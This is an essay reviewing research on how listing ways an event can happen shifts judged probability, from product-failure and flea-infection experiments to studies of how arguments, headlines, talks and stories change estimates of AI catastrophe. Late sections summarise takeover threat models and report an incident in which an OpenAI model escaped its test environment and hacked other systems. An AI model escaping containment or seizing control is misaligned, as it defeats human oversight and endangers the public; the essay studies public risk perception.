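In Redden and Frederick's studies, a loss of simplicity made events seem less likely, but simplicity itself can also lower a judged probability. *Keep It Simple?* (2024) combined six experiments with customer satisfaction data from Consumer Reports (N = 147,600) and found that when people thought a brand was simple, they judged its products or services less likely to fail.

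The two findings are compatible because one concerns the product and the other concerns the description of an event. A coffee machine with many parts has more that can break, so its complexity is a reason to expect a failure, whereas a sentence with many clauses is only harder to read. A list of faults ("the pump, the heating element, the grinder, the valve or anything else") could have both effects, because it makes the failure sound complicated and also shows readers that the machine is complicated. Someone who knew little about coffee machines might then judge a failure more likely, while a repairer, who learns nothing from the list, might judge it less likely.

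### Imagining why a product might fail

A list can be hard to generate as well as to read. Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, studied what they call mental unpacking, in which people supply the reasons themselves. Consumers who imagined why a product might fail judged failure more probable than those who imagined no reasons. But as the amount of mental unpacking increased, the judged probability rose and then fell, in an inverted U.

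Biswas and colleagues propose two opposing processes. Each cause a person imagines makes failure seem more probable, but the growing difficulty of finding another cause makes it seem less probable. People think of the obvious causes first, so later ones raise the judged probability less and take more effort to find.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the curve. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of failure, and the first five reasons add 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. If the effort of finding each reason subtracts 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, the judgment moves to 28%, 33%, 34%, 31% and 25%. It peaks at the third reason, but a person who stopped at five would still give a higher answer than one who had imagined none.

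That last point limits what we can conclude from the inverted U about the reversed unpacking effect, because the curve describes a drop from its own peak, not from the packed judgment. In the invented case, a sixth reason that added nothing and took away 9 points would bring the judgment down to 16%, below the starting point. Whether real judgments fall that far depends on how many reasons people have to find and how quickly they run out of them.

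*Side effects may include* (2025) describes a well-known experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that found a similar conflict. Participants recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, then rated how assertive they were. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, yet they generally rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Twelve examples were hard to recall, and that difficulty affected their ratings more than the extra examples did.

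### Hard to read and hard to imagine

Psychologists usually divide such feelings into two major forms, processing fluency and accessibility experiences (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017). Redden and Frederick's account concerns fluency, or how easily people take in what is on the page, while the product failure account concerns accessibility, or how easily something comes to mind.

The difference matters because difficulty in imagining causes can be evidence that few exist. If someone who knows toasters well cannot think of a fourth way for one to break, there may be few ways. The inference is weak for someone who knows nothing about toasters, and it goes wrong if the person forgets that the first three causes are as likely as they were before. The effort of reading "June, July or August", by contrast, is not evidence about when people are born.

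The remedies differ too. Clearer layout or shorter phrases should make a list easier to read, but they would not help a person who is struggling to think of another cause. That person would be better off with a list written by someone else. On the product failure account, such a list spares readers the effort of thinking of causes, so that effort need not make a long list backfire.

A reader who meets the residual category, "or any other cause", after ten familiar causes may try to think of an eleventh, fail, and conclude that little remains. A long list of good examples could therefore make further causes harder to think of, as well as making the description harder to process. In the diversity experiments of Hadjichristidis and colleagues, people who found it easier to think of further examples gave slightly higher probabilities (r = .153), although ease did not explain the diversity effect.

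That correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the answers, and it may be an artifact of combining people who judged car ownership with people who judged illness. If other cars come to mind more easily than other illnesses, and owning a car seems more probable than having been ill, ease and probability will be correlated even if neither influences the other. The researchers had traced another correlation in the same data to this kind of mixing.

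### Drops that reading difficulty does not explain

Two earlier results count against replacing the other explanations with difficulty alone, even though unusual examples are presumably harder to process than ordinary ones. In the experiment about Sarah, "horses" lowered the judgment and "tarantulas" did not, although "horses" is the shorter and more familiar word. In the photograph experiments, the same list, which included "crosswalk", lowered the judgment beside a sink but not beside a road.

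A defender of the fluency account could reply that an idea is easier to process when it fits its context, so a crosswalk is harder to process for someone who has just been thinking about a sink. This may be true, but "hard to process" would then mean much the same as "a poor fit". The other explanations already predict the drop in judged probability from poor fit, so the fluency account would lose most of what distinguishes it from them.

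In experiments on task duration, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people gave longer estimates when the question named a slow part of a task than when it named a quick one. Both wordings add detail, so the difference would not appear if harder processing simply lowered every estimate.

Diverse lists are also hard for the account to explain. Readers should find Warsaw, Budapest and Prague easier to process than Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, because the first three cities are more closely related. If effort lowered the judgment, the diverse list should have received lower answers, but it received higher ones.

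Research on severity makes that result more puzzling. *Alternation between different types of evidence attenuates judgments of severity* (2017) reports experiments in which people judged how serious the damage to an orchard was. As the percentage of spoiled fruit rose, judged severity rose more slowly when the damage came from both mold and insects than when it came from only one of them. The response was also weaker when people saw frequent switches between mold and insect damage than when they saw all of one kind and then all of the other. Redden and Stephen Hoch had published a related finding in 2009, that variety reduces perceived quantity.

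By analogy, a list that jumps from one kind of cause to another should make the total seem smaller, which is the opposite of the diversity effect. One possible reason is that variety makes it harder to keep a running total of damage, as people had to do in the orchard experiments, but easier to imagine a category from three examples, as people reading about European cities had to do. No experiment has settled this, so it is unclear whether grouping similar items in a long list would raise or lower the judged probability.

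### A short odd list and a long ordinary one

The most direct way to separate difficulty from atypicality is to compare a short list of atypical examples with low support to a long list of typical ones. A different group would read each list, and a third group would read the packed question. For death from a natural cause, the short list might name only asthma, while the long one would name heart disease, cancer, stroke and several other causes that people readily think of.

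| Version | Narrow interpretation conjecture | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, atypical examples with low support | Clear drop | Small drop at most |
| Long list, typical examples | No change | Clear drop |

A short list of typical examples and a long list of atypical ones would complete the design and show whether the two effects add up. Separate raters would first have to confirm that the typical examples come to mind easily and have similar support. Otherwise, later items on the long list of typical examples might be weaker than earlier ones, and averaging would also predict a lower judged probability.

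Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The experiment about Sarah came closest to making half of it, because it varied how well the example fitted while keeping the list the same length. It could also have tested Redden and Frederick's claim about familiar details if some students had memorized an example and then read a question that named it. On their account, naming an example that is already fresh in memory adds less, so the drop in judged probability from the extra words should be easier to see.

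There also seems to be no direct replication of Redden and Frederick's studies. Redden's publication list, which runs to 2024, contains no later paper on unpacking. Six studies with results in the same direction are better evidence than a single experiment, but all six come from the same two researchers. Work by Sloman and others did not find the drop when the listed examples were typical.

Related research on fluency gives another reason for caution. Some psychologists have proposed that a hard-to-read typeface makes people reason more carefully, because they take the difficulty as a warning that the problem is hard. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists several studies that found such benefits and several others that did not find or could not replicate them. Those failures concern the quality of reasoning, so they do not contradict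 Redden and Frederick, but they do show that making a problem feel difficult has not had reliable effects in experiments.

The typeface method would still suit the question about lists, because it makes a description harder to read without changing its content. If people treat difficulty as a sign that something is unlikely, "born in the summer" should seem less probable in a blurred font than in a clear one. If difficulty mainly makes people think harder, a blurred font should help them notice that "June, July or August" means the same thing, and the gap between the probabilities they give the two descriptions should shrink.

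## Infection from flea bites: when each pathway has its own low probability

In most of the experiments so far, people had to judge for themselves how likely each example was. In 2023 Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor published experiments in which participants were told the probabilities. Participants read that every person had a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. Some read that the whole 58% came from one kind of flea. Others read about seven kinds, each responsible for between 7% and 10%, totaling the same 58%. The second group judged the infection less likely.

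Karmarkar and Kupor call this the Unlikelihood Effect. The seven kinds of flea are pathways, meaning different ways the same outcome can happen. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) used the original data and six new experiments to trace much of the drop to a minority of participants who gave very low answers.

### What the figures added to the list

One of the original experiments separates the effect of listing the kinds of flea from the effect of giving a probability for each. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers, the Less Fearful They Become* reports that 390 people all read about the 58% chance. Those who also read about the various kinds of flea, without figures, thought a bite more likely, which is the classic unpacking effect. The effect reversed among those who read about the kinds of flea with a probability for each,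 who thought a bite less likely.

The drop appeared in all 13 of Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, which included both bad outcomes and good ones, such as winning a lottery. According to their abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, it occurred even when people read the outcome's total probability. Learning about a low-probability pathway also lowered the judged probability when that pathway made the outcome more likely. For instance, adding a 2% pathway to a 25% risk raises it to 27%, yet people may judge the risk to be smaller than before.

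Karmarkar and Kupor explain this by analogy with persuasion. A message can change someone's attitude by prompting favorable or unfavorable thoughts. Similarly, a series of figures such as 8% and 10% may prompt thoughts that the outcome is unlikely, which lower the judged probability of the whole. On this account, a person could know that the total is 58% and still feel that the infection is unlikely.

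### Ways to combine seven figures

Ingendahl and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that some people miss the total or miscalculate it. If the seven figures are 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, for example, the answer depends on what a reader does with them.

| What the reader does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Adds the seven figures | 58% |
| Treats them as independent risks that can overlap | 45% |
| Adds them, then takes that share of the 58% | 34% |
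| Averages them | 8.3% |
| Takes one of them, such as 8%, as a share of the 58% | 4.6% |

Only the sum of the pathways' probabilities is correct, because an event's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of the mutually exclusive ways it can occur (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009, *Understanding cumulative risk*). If one person could catch the infection from two kinds of flea, the sum would count that person twice and exceed the true total. The stated total of 58% rules out this overlap.

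The answers of 34% and 4.6% both come from an ambiguity in the text. A reader may take the 58% to be the chance of a bite that *could* cause the infection, and then take the smaller figures to be the percentages of bitten people whom each kind of flea infects.

People also average probabilities in other settings. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, report that people typically average the numbers when several advisers give probability forecasts. Averaging is often sensible here, because two advisers who each say 60% are estimating the same chance. But if two kinds of flea each infect 8% of people, those are separate chances, and together the fleas infect 16%. The figures look alike in both problems, so a reader has to understand the situation to know whether to average or add.

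People sometimes add risks instead of averaging them. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, used a production line on which each step can independently go wrong. With error rates of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the chance of at least one error is 7.8%. Adding the rates gives a close estimate of 8%, while averaging them gives 2%. Juslin and colleagues found that people had some grasp of how such risks combine but relied on a variety of additive shortcuts. They also describe a 1997 study by James Doyle in which many participants added up yearly risks, while some gave the average regardless of the length of time.

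A minority of people can therefore be expected to misunderstand the problem. McCloy and colleagues report that 16% of Doyle's participants who judged natural hazards, and 28% of those who judged contraceptive failure, did not realize that the chance of at least one bad outcome grows with time.

### A cluster of very low answers

A minority of that size can lower an average considerably, as in the example of the misread question about the businessman's trip. If 80 out of 100 people answer 58% and the other 20 average the figures and answer 8%, the mean is 48%. The mean would also be 48% if all 100 people felt slightly reassured and answered 48%. Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation suggests a general shift like this, whereas Ingendahl and colleagues predicted a separate cluster of low answers.

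The original data mostly showed the cluster. In 8 of the experiments, answers from people who read several probabilities had more than one peak. Most answers were near the true total, and a small proportion were very low.

Ingendahl and colleagues then used quantile regression, which compares the two groups at different points in the ranking of answers from lowest to highest. In the invented example, the answer a tenth of the way up the ranking falls from 58% to 8%, but the middle answer stays the same. The real flea data were much the same, with a large difference at the 10% and 20% points that disappeared higher up. Across the experiments, the differences were mainly in the lowest 10% to 30% of answers. There were two exceptions, so they concluded that a few participants drove the effect "substantially but not exclusively".

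The materials may have contributed to the low answers. In five of the original experiments, people who saw several probabilities never saw the total, and in two others they saw it only on an earlier page. These people had to add the figures or remember the total, whereas the comparison group had one number in front of them.

In one original experiment, participants listed their thoughts and marked those about the outcome being unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues found that 77% marked none of their thoughts, and about 5% marked all of theirs. The effect disappeared when they removed that 5%. If "unlikely" thoughts cause the effect, it should disappear without the people who have them, so this result does not decide between the two explanations. The 77% is more of a problem for the original account, since it suggests that low figures do not prompt these thoughts in most people.

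### Participants explain their answers

Ingendahl and colleagues recorded their plans for all six experiments in advance. In the first, 192 people answered the flea question by moving a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The slider showed no numbers, but the computer recorded a value from 0 to 100. On the next page, participants saw their value and were asked how they had arrived at it.

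Among people who read about one kind of flea, 84% mentioned the 58% figure in their explanation, compared with 61% of those who read about seven kinds. The drop in judged probability was very large for people who did not mention the figure (d = 1.17) and close to zero for those who did (d = 0.10, p = .741).

Two coders also judged whether each explanation showed a misunderstanding of the problem. Some participants had averaged the figures. Others had used outside knowledge, such as the fact that some people never report an infection, which is reasonable but departs from the information given. The drop was much larger among people who misunderstood (d = 1.61) than among the others (d = 0.40).

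At least one coder saw a misunderstanding in 47 of the 192 explanations, but both coders did in only 24. When the researchers counted only those 24 as misunderstandings, the drop among the remaining participants was no longer significant.

People also gave their explanations after they had answered. Someone who has just learned that they answered 57 has an obvious reason to mention 58%, while someone who answered 10 has a reason to leave it out, even if they noticed it. Mentioning the total is therefore an imperfect sign of having used it. Ingendahl and colleagues accept that people may have justified their low answers after the fact, so they next changed what people saw before answering.

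### A pie chart and a problem about cars

The next three experiments used the flea question with about 400 people each. One repeated it unchanged. Another added a pie chart of the seven probabilities. In the third, participants first read about a town where 74% of people own exactly one car, including 8% who own a Ford and 11% who own a Honda. They had to type in how likely people in the town were to own a car before answering the flea question.

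The last two of the six experiments tested the same aids on different material. In one, 400 people judged how likely a shortage of vitamin B12 is to harm the immune system. The harm could occur either through one protein, with a probability of 96%, or through any of 21 proteins, with a probability of 2% to 8% each. They read that the shortage affects at most one protein in any one person, so the figures had to be added. In the other, about 600 people read about an 86% chance of an allergic inflammation, either from one pollen or split between two, at 46% and 40%.

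| Scenario | Help given | Size of the drop (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleas | None | 0.70 |
| Fleas | Pie chart | 0.23 |
| Fleas | Problem about cars | 0.00 |
| Vitamin B12 | None | 1.39 |
| Vitamin B12 | Pie chart | 0.87 |
| Pollen | None | 0.85 |
| Pollen | Arithmetic problem | 0.37 |

Both aids reduced the drop wherever the researchers tried them, but only the problem about cars removed it. The comparison among the flea experiments has a weakness because the researchers ran them as separate studies a few days apart and did not randomly assign people to them. In the vitamin and pollen experiments, they randomly assigned people to get help or not, and the drop was again smaller with help.

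The arithmetic problem shows that people can do the sum, so those who get the flea question wrong may not see that it calls for one. A defender of the original account could object that the problem also changes the task, because someone who has just typed in a percentage may treat the slider as another place to enter one, when the question was meant to capture how likely the infection feels. But many people in the first experiment already treated the slider that way without any practice, since they complained that it had no numbers to help them find 58.

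In several of the experiments, participants took a memory check after giving their judgment. In the pie chart version of the flea question, they had to type in the percentage from the opening sentence. The researchers then excluded those who got it wrong, 58 people who had read about seven fleas and 26 who had read about one. After these exclusions, the small drop that remained with the pie chart shrank to d = 0.08, which was not significant. Because the seven-flea group lost more than twice as many people, the remaining groups may differ in attention or skill with numbers as well as in what they had read.

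The check worked less well for the vitamin question, where people who saw 21 figures had to estimate the total because they had never seen it. The researchers had decided to accept answers within 4 points of 96%, which made 107 people right. However, 76 of them had answered 100%, which may have been a guess, and only 8 gave the exact figure. Excluding the answers of 100% made the effect disappear, but it left only 31 people in the group that had read about 21 proteins.

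Missed totals and bad arithmetic have the most trouble explaining the pollen experiment. Everyone read the 86%, there were only two figures to add, and the text described the 40% as an additional chance. The drop was still large, and it remained significant after the researchers excluded people who had forgotten the total or got the practice problem wrong. The pollen scenario was also one of the two in which the original drop had not come mainly from very low answers. "Unlikely" thoughts may play a part, or the low figures may change what people think the ends of the slider mean.

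Ingendahl and colleagues mention another possible explanation, from Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 revision of support theory. A list can lower the judgment if people mentally merge similar pathways back into one event, which the theory calls repacking. Seven kinds of flea would be easy to merge. However, merging alone does not explain why the list of fleas raised the judgment when it had no figures.

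### Any flea or a specific flea

Some people may give a low answer because they are judging the risk from one specific flea rather than from any flea. In a supplementary experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately how likely people were to catch the infection "from a specific flea" and "from any type of flea". Reading about seven kinds of flea greatly lowered answers to the first question, as it should, because the correct answer to that question is roughly 8%. It had no effect on answers to the second.

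The original question began with "In total", which should have made its meaning clear, but people are more likely to notice a contrast between two questions than two words at the start of one. This is better evidence for misreading than the diversity experiments, in which only a few vague categories caused much confusion. It also suggests that asking about the whole and a part side by side is an easy remedy.

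In another supplementary experiment, the researchers gave the flea probabilities as numbers of people. This helped less, reducing the drop without removing it. McCloy and colleagues had found no reliable difference in accuracy between frequencies and percentages in problems about accumulating risk. Wording that directed people to the relevant group of cases did help.

### Who shows the effect

The lower judgments in the flea experiments may have a different cause from those in the horse and penguin experiments. Culex and aedes fleas are no less typical as sources of a flea-borne infection than the single flea in the comparison text, and naming them lowered the judged probability only when Karmarkar and Kupor gave a probability for each. Atypical examples therefore don't explain the flea results. Bad arithmetic can't explain the horse results either, because the question about Sarah contained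 no numbers.

The flea question also has a correct answer, so researchers can identify the people who get it wrong. By contrast, they can't tell whether a student who gives Sarah a 30% chance of hating some types of pets was influenced by the horses or just thinks that happy children love animals. The 12-point drop in the average could mean that nearly every student answered slightly lower, or that one in four answered 48 points lower and the rest ignored the horses.

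An average can even hide people who react in the opposite way. Ingendahl and colleagues give the example of the truth effect, in which most people are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated. A 2021 study by Martin Schnuerch and colleagues found that some people are consistently less likely to believe repeated statements.

To find out which people respond to atypical examples, researchers could ask each person many packed and unpacked questions about comparable events and see whose answers reliably fall when the examples are atypical. Comparing the full spread of packed and unpacked answers would be easier, since it needs only data from existing experiments. If the lowest answers moved much more than the middle ones, a theory about how people in general judge categories would be explaining an effect that occurs in only a minority of them.

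## Arguments and stories about AI catastrophe: how readers' estimates moved

Nobody appears to have published a direct test for a reversed unpacking effect in judgments of AI risk. Such a test would compare people's answers about an AI catastrophe with and without a list of ways it could happen. Researchers have instead given people arguments, headlines, stories or a talk about the dangers of AI, then asked for a single overall judgment.

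These studies are most like the part of the experiment about Sarah in which students memorized "horses" and then answered the packed question, because the text mentions a pathway but the question does not. Unlike a list of words, a text also gives reasons. If a reader's estimate rises, the text may have brought an overlooked pathway to mind or made a familiar one more convincing. If the estimate falls, the reader may simply have found the argument weak.

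### One argument between two estimates

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The survey polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI is to make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

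In the large round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%, a small change given that estimates averaged 24% overall, with a median of 11%. Among 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If everyone who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which AI Impacts introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling argument, although it ranked third from the bottom in raising their estimates. Some may have been rating the claim about music, which is quite believable. Either way, a high rating for an argument is poor evidence that it changed anyone's estimate.

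The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control. One of them, from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent ranked lower. One of these, from the same source, describes a chain of events in which people build systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to the systems.

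Another poll could easily rank the arguments differently. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and about 16 of those changed their answer. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that pathways involving human misuse have more support than pathways involving rogue machines.

### Why some estimates fell

In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, often while describing the argument as fairly compelling. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. It reports removing them in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall in those rounds.

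Support theory can explain this drop, even though the drop looks like a reversed unpacking effect. The counterarguments gave reasons to expect no catastrophe rather than naming forms of the catastrophe, so they added support to the alternative.

The argument from expert opinion did worst in the large round, below even the one about music. Participants read that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. One reader of the results pointed out that many participants had started well above 5%, so the figure may have lowered their estimates. That would be reasonable, since an expert's 5% is another estimate of the same total probability.

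The written comments do little to explain changes in individual estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero, explaining that some people expect AI to turn out badly but most expect it to be good for future technology. AI Impacts often found it hard to reconcile people's comments, ratings and changes in probability.

The answer format also affected the estimates. People using a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People choosing between buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

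According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of 1 in some number. Since the answer format can change estimates this much, a shift of one or two points after reading an argument is weak evidence of what people believe.

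### Articles, headlines and a public talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, found larger rises in two studies. In December 2022 it showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video and asked them, before and after, how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

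The group repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven media items. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the average estimate rose for every item, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Articles from *Time* were among the items with the largest and the smallest rises, so the outlet alone does not explain the differences.

Longer articles also tended to make more people name AI, or rank it higher, among possible causes of extinction. Redden and Frederick's account of reading difficulty might suggest the opposite. But a longer article can also contain better evidence, and the articles differed in author, style and argument.

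Neither study had a comparison group. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can guess what the researchers expect, and some may change their answers to match.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided that problem by comparing separate groups. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants each read five headlines with their opening lines about one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between groups.

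Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. As a share of the scale's length, that is about half the rise on the five-point scale.

For the capability question, participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. Someone can become more convinced that AI could destroy humanity without thinking that it is more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question might mix different judgments, and in later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

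The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and there was no consistent sign that it does. In May the headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less serious (adjusted p = .051), but this did not happen again in June. The experiments cannot show the effect of listing pathways, because the control group read nothing. Testing that would have required a comparison group that read equally alarming headlines without pathways.

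The most recent study to ask for a probability took place at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

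The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the shift look larger than it was for most people.

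The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

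The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' rise was not just a matter of having more room to move up. The pattern fits Redden and Frederick's distinction between new and familiar detail. Ordinary persuasion would explain it equally well, since experts had probably already heard these arguments and made up their minds. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers gave it. Some people may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a different talk, such as one that argued for the same level of danger without describing how it might come about.

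Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation, yet estimates rose. In AI Impacts' first round, written counterarguments were associated with lower estimates. One difference is that Soares could reply to Kestin. A reader of AI Impacts' results had suggested adding a response to each counterargument, to test whether the fall came from the counterarguments' content or just their presence. Nobody has compared the two formats directly.

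### Vivid stories

A story about one victim is another way to add detail. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each, about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions: one was about an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

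Every story raised concern about AI risks, and the stories about individuals raised it slightly more than the others (b = 0.06, p = .016). Readers also found those stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. One figure caption reverses the vividness result, but the analysis matches the text.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying detail while keeping the subject the same. But both versions describe the same pathway, so the experiment compares two ways of telling it, not a list of cases with no list. It also measured concern instead of probability, and a reader can worry more about deepfakes after reading about one victim without thinking deepfakes are more common.

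Most of the stories came from news reports. The exception, a hypothetical future story about a nerve agent designed with AI, was the most compelling, so a story can affect people even if its events have not happened. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected that AI takeover scenarios seem to backfire when too specific, but gave no data. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI systems as if they had minds may make speculative dangers vivid, and its authors call for research on whether it does.

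*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, found evidence of a drawback to frightening texts. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. Participants then rated the risk from 1 to 7 and estimated its likelihood within five and ten years.

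The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers choosing the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the effect of fear. All three articles named the same two pathways, so unpacking cannot explain the differences in their effects. The differences do suggest that a list of far-fetched pathways might lower a judged probability by making readers trust the writer less.

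Two smaller studies compared different kinds of text. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* gave 100 Americans a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems might pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. The story raised concern most and the summary of expert concern came second, although expert opinion had done worst in AI Impacts' poll. The four texts did not differ significantly (p = .179). Participants rated their change in concern on a scale with three options for "more" and only one for "less", which may have encouraged them to report a rise.

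*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 87 of whom reached the final part. Field randomly assigned participants one of four readings: a summary of the problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after the reading, they rated their agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

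Participants' answers shifted slightly toward concern, but not significantly, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Some participants objected to predictions made by extending a trend line, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". With roughly 20 people per reading, the survey could have missed a modest change in either direction.

Even long exposure to opposing arguments may not move people with firm views. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

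### Persuasive messages and a real incident

Campaigners usually want to know which message will make people act, which is a different question from how likely people think a catastrophe is. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 26% of Americans disagreed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, a view someone can hold at almost any estimate of the risk.

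*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, one pathway to catastrophe, did better than messages about existential risk in general. If naming a single pathway always made the danger seem smaller, one would expect the opposite. But the messages also differed in other ways, and participants were not judging probability.

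Vivid messages did not always work either. The mental health messages scored poorly largely because of one, a very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Ward and colleagues' stories may have worked better because they had more space to introduce a victim and explain what happened.

The newest test suggests that a real case can persuade people when a warning does not. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial. The first version supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

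The second version replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and it gives no probabilities. The incident is also new evidence about what AI systems do, so learning of it gives people a good reason to raise their estimate, which reading a list of pathways they already knew about does not.

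## Lists of AI catastrophe pathways: what would lower the judged risk and what would raise it

Journalists and campaigners publish lists of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, lists weapons that AI helps people build, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a concentration of power, and AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. Nobody has tested how such lists affect estimates of the total risk, so the best guide is what each explanation of the unpacking experiments predicts for them.

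### Three published accounts

Yudkowsky and Soares give one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI system called Sable, which ends in human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made in the story may seem plausible, but if there are ten choices and each has a 70% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the whole story has only about a 3% chance. They are more confident about the ending because they think many paths lead to it.

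*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the same website, uses the chess program Stockfish to show how an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it. A person who plays against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The comparison doesn't establish whether AI catastrophe is such an outcome, because people expect Stockfish to win because of its past games, and no comparable record exists for AI systems taking over the world.

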